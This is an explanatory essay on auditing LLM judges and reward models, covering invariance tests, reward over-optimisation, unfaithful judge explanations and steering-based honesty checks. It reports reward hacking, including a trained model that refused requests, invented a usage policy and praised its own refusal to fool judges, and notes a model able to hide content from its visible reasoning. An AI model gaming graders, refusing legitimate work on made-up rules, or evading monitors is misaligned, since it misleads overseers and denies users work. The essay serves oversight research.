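Suppose an LLM judge compares two 300-page proofs that no mathematician has had time to read. An auditor can still test the judge by swapping the order of the proofs or changing the name on a title page. If the judge then picks a different proof, it has violated an invariance requirement, regardless of which proof is better.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a test built on this principle. LLM judges compared two summaries of a document, one by an LLM and one by an older program. The researchers presented the summaries with no labels, with true labels, with swapped labels, with a credible but meaningless badge, and with swapped labels that were then corrected. The labels and badges affected the judges even though the summaries stayed the same. The researchers also measured how often a judge declared a tie between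 identical or nearly identical summaries, where the right verdict is known without reading the document.

An auditor can also plant an error, such as a reversed inequality, in one of the proofs and check whether the proof's score falls. This test is less conclusive because the altered step may already have been wrong, and a planted error is probably easier to notice than a strong model's own mistakes.

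A judge that can't follow the argument in a proof could pass all these tests and still prefer the worse of two proofs, because it relies on a feature nobody thought to vary. Measuring that kind of failure requires known outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, measures the share of failed attempts that a judge passes (the false-pass rate), which requires knowing which attempts failed.

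Researchers often use stronger judges in place of known outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such judges, cites a comparison between a weak judge and a panel of leading models. On medical questions, the weak judge had 10.3% false positives (crediting an answer with something the panel thought it lacked) and 6.8% false negatives. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. On the harder half of a set of disputed grading items, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% (guessing would give 50%).

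A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that combining judges does not remove the biases they share. Discarding answers they disagree on can also remove the cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

When the work is too hard for any available judge to evaluate, the auditor has to test a judge on the hardest tasks whose answers people can establish, then assume that its accuracy carries over to harder ones. Invariance tests can't confirm that assumption.

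### How training against a judge goes wrong

Reward over-optimisation happens when a model's score from its judge keeps rising but the quality of its answers stops improving or falls. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Its researchers let one "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against these imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the relationship as

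R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. The constants α and β depend on the imitation's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20, and is back to zero when the divergence reaches about 148. A developer who watched only the imitation's score wouldn't see the fall.

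The usual penalty for drifting from the original model didn't solve the problem in the 2022 experiments. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the imitation's score without measurably improving the gold score, so its benefit seems to come from keeping the model close to where it started. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

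Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model the largest possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by only log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

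More data is therefore an inefficient way to make a judge safe to optimise against, and the formula may overstate how much it helps. The labels came from the gold model itself, with at most random noise. If the people who supply preferences share a bias, more of their comparisons will teach the reward model that bias more accurately.

LLM judges can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

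A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. This raised late science scores by 6 to 7 points, but they were still at least 16 points below their peak.

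### When the second judge is fooled too

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the model learns. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models against the small judges. When the small judge gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, as expected. When the small judge reasoned in writing first, the trained models scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too.

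The researchers then read the answers and found that one model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy against it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The scoring instructions for the larger judge already included a rule meant to prevent such tricks. A person who read a few of the answers would presumably have noticed the problem.

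After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the larger judge on a fixed set of answers. The difference in training was large, so an auditor who tested them only on fixed answers would have had little warning of it.

Scores designed to catch gaming can fail too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, a model learned to look competent while becoming less useful, and training inflated the diagnostic score meant to reveal this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a related danger when the judge has no reference answer. The model trained against it can learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

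### When a repeat audit is due

In the planted-bias experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models exploited the judge's bias in six of eight runs. They generally found it sooner when the rewarded feature was already associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. The earliest exploitation began at step 68, in a run with a ratio of 1.02, and the latest at step 478, in a run with a ratio of 0.53.

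An auditor can calculate the same ratio for every cue on the list before a long training run. Cues that partly indicate quality, such as structure or a reassuring tone, may need the closest monitoring because ordinary training will make them more common anyway.

Training logs can also reveal the problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automated agent without access to the judge flagged all six exploited runs. The trained model's activations may help too. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the language model trained against it exploited this until training collapsed. The researchers could distinguish the language model's activations on over-optimised answers from those on normal ones, but their illustration used only eight answers of each kind.

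During training, a developer could reasonably have a second judge and a few people grade new answers every few dozen steps. A full repeat audit is due when any of these things happens:

- The training judge's score rises while the second judge's score or the human ratings stall.
- The trained model has drifted further from the original than it had in the last audit.
- A listed cue becomes much more common in high-scoring answers.
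- Someone changes the judge, its instructions or the model in training.

The repeat audit should use the trained model's newest answers, since the old test set would mostly repeat the old result.

### Whether written reasons disclose the cue

Many LLM judges now explain their verdicts, and an auditor might hope to find the biases by reading the explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judges. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as the year of writing or the author's education, and swapped the labels. They recorded how much the swap changed the judge's choices and how often its stated reason mentioned the label. These are some of their results:

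| Judge | Label | Texts | Change in how often the judge chose the first text (percentage points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
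| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Across all the labels and judges, the average change was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, while the judges mentioned the label in their reasons 10% and 2% of the time. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the judge often mentioned a label that barely affected its choices. Someone who relied on the explanations would have suspected Qwen3-235B of racial bias and missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent writing.

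The experiment was harder for the judges than it needed to be. They were instructed to give a verdict before a brief reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. All six judges are also old models now.

Mentions of a cue are also hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. The researchers used LLMs to detect when a model admitted that a hint had influenced it. When one of these detectors reported an admission, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time.

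Asking for reasons before the verdict doesn't guarantee good ones. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 LLMs list their reasons and then choose between two answers. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the reasons human experts had given. In one example, which asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer. o3's reasons included that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised emoji and clear labels and matched none of the experts' four reasons.

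Wang and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, although a judge can give a superficial reason without intending to deceive. A simpler explanation is that a judge choosing between two options can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers with faulty reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely. In pairwise judging, the probability of a correct choice with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small open judge.

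Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model states and the actual causes of its outputs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that when reinforcement learning makes a model exploit a spurious signal more often, the model doesn't mention the signal more often.

The order in which a judge works may matter more than whether it explains its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes on each summary with quotations from the source, then locked the notes and had the judges score from the notes alone. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to labels than they were in ordinary judging. This method can't help when the judge misreads the source.

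A cue mentioned in the judge's reasons therefore still has to be tested to see whether it affected the verdict. Reasons that mention no cue are very weak evidence that none affected it.

### Giving the judge a more honest answer to compare

Steering can also help a judge detect faults in another model's answers. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA). JUSSA steers the model under examination towards honesty, has it answer again, and shows the judge both answers. It does not change the judge's activations.

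The steering vector comes from a single example. The researchers take a prompt x that provokes a dishonest answer, together with an honest answer y, and find the vector v that makes the honest answer most likely despite the prompt. It minimises

−Σ log P(next token of y | earlier tokens of y, x, v)

They tested JUSSA on comments that Gemma-2-2B wrote about 300 poems. Some prompts asked for objectivity and others added "I really like the poem", which tends to produce flattery. GPT-4.1 nano rated each comment's sycophancy from 1 to 10. These are the percentages of poems for which it rated the provoked comment higher, the same or lower, with the average ratings:

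| What the judge saw | Higher (correct) | Same | Lower | Average, objective prompt | Average, provoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at a time | 42.3 | 57.0 | 1.0 | 1.57 | 2.46 |
| Each comment with a steered alternative (JUSSA) | 76.7 | 20.7 | 2.7 | 3.53 | 6.00 |
| Both comments together | 88.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 3.22 | 4.65 |

JUSSA recovered most of the advantage of seeing both comments together, which a judge normally can't do because nobody has the honest version. It also raised the average rating of the objective comments to 3.53, higher than the flattering comments had averaged without it. A developer who flagged everything rated above 3 would therefore need to raise the threshold to avoid many false alarms.

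A second test used 520 questions designed to provoke 13 kinds of manipulation, such as selective evidence, false urgency and subtle promotion of AI assistance. Eshuijs and colleagues trained the vector on one example of false credentials but report better detection in every category. The gains varied. Three categories, including false credentials, gave unclear results even when the judge saw both answers, partly because some of the answers meant to be honest were already manipulative.

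It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from honesty. None of the three setups gave the judge a second, unsteered answer to the same prompt, so part of the gain might come from having something to compare. The answering model was also very small. A companion post, *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty*, reports that another model's flattery was so extreme ("Wow.") that the judge had a much easier time without help. The researchers haven't tested learned manipulation that a model produces without being prompted to, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

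To oversee a stronger model, JUSSA would need access to that model's weights, a steering vector that makes the model more honest, and a judge that can recognise the more honest answer. The last condition is the hardest to check. If the judge can't tell which of two technical arguments has a hidden flaw, a steered answer may only give it another argument it can't follow.

### Who can look inside a judge

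Counterfactual pairs require only the judge's outputs, but steering, ablation and probes require its weights, so published internal audits have mostly used open models. Some audits that use only outputs have also been run on open models. Wang and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on an open reward model, and they recommend that developers routinely run such lightweight audits when building reward models. Size is another obstacle, as circuits were already unstable in the 27-billion-parameter judge that Feldhus and colleagues studied.

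There is some evidence that laboratories examine their own graders. Two examples from OpenAI are its rubric method, ARGO, and its investigation of reinforcement-learning runs in which graders had accidentally seen models' chains of thought. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Outside reviews like this are useful, but they depend on the laboratory choosing to publish its evidence.

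Anthropic tests whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, a bias that would matter in a judge. This is an ordinary invariance test on stated authorship. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for Haiku 4.5.

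Anthropic's April card also has a section on "unverbalized grader awareness", which is when a model is aware of a grader but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on stated grader awareness, self-recognition bias and analyses of the model's internals. These sections cover the trained model, and none of the card's headings mentions an audit of the reward models used to train it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and gave outside testers versions of the finished model.

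The September card gives another reason not to rely on written explanations. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A developer who used such a model as a judge would need to be just as cautious about its reasoning.

Outsiders could do much more with limited access. A laboratory could let them submit edited answers to a reward model and see the scores, which would allow most tests of the model's behavior without releasing the weights. Tests of its internals would require supervised access or laboratory staff to run the outsiders' experiments.

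### A decision procedure

Before testing, the developer should write down which tasks the judge will grade, which model it will oversee, and whether its verdicts will be used for reports, for choosing answers or for training. The same bias can be tolerable in a report and dangerous in a training signal. The audit then goes in this order:

1. Test the invariance and dependence requirements on new answers from the model the judge will oversee.
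2. Measure the false-pass rate on the hardest related tasks with known outcomes.
3. Search for unlisted cues, using internal tools where the weights are available, and confirm each finding by editing answers.
4. Train a model against the judge for a trial period, at least as far as the real run will go, and have people or known outcomes check the results.
5. Have blind auditors look for planted biases of the expected kind and strength, to find out what a clean result is worth.

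The evidence then points to one of three decisions:

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A cue that the overseen model can easily produce still moves too many verdicts after repair; or the judge passes too much work known to be bad; or quality fell in trial training while the judge's score rose |
| Limited use with human checks | The judge passes the first two tests, but the real tasks are harder than any with known outcomes, or nobody has measured the audit's detection rate, or the trial run was too short |
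| Deployment | The judge passes all the tests, its accuracy holds up as the tasks with known outcomes get harder, and the developer has set conditions for repeating the audit and withdrawing the judge |

A clean internal audit shouldn't outweigh a failed outside test, because a cue that changes verdicts is a problem even if no one can find it in the activations. A suspicious feature is a good reason to run more outside tests, but it isn't enough on its own to reject the judge. No published audit appears to meet the conditions for deployment on work that people can't check, so current evidence supports at most limited use on such work.

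Under limited use, the judge can hold work back, but people remain responsible for what is accepted. Suppose a model submits 1,000 pieces of work, of which 20 have a serious flaw, and the judge passes 20% of the flawed pieces and rejects 5% of the sound ones. People then review 65 rejected pieces, of which 49 are sound. Reviewing the sound pieces takes time but does little harm. The judge also passes 935 pieces, including four flawed ones. If people check 300 of the 935 at random, they have nearly an 80% chance of seeing at least one flawed piece.

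The experts who check the sampled work still have to recognise its flaws, so they need far more time and better tools than ordinary review allows. A classifier that predicts degraded verdicts from the judge's activations could suggest further pieces to check, but it shouldn't replace the random sample, because it may miss cues absent from its training. If the experts can't settle even the sampled cases, the developer can't estimate how much flawed work the judge approves and should not rely on its approval.
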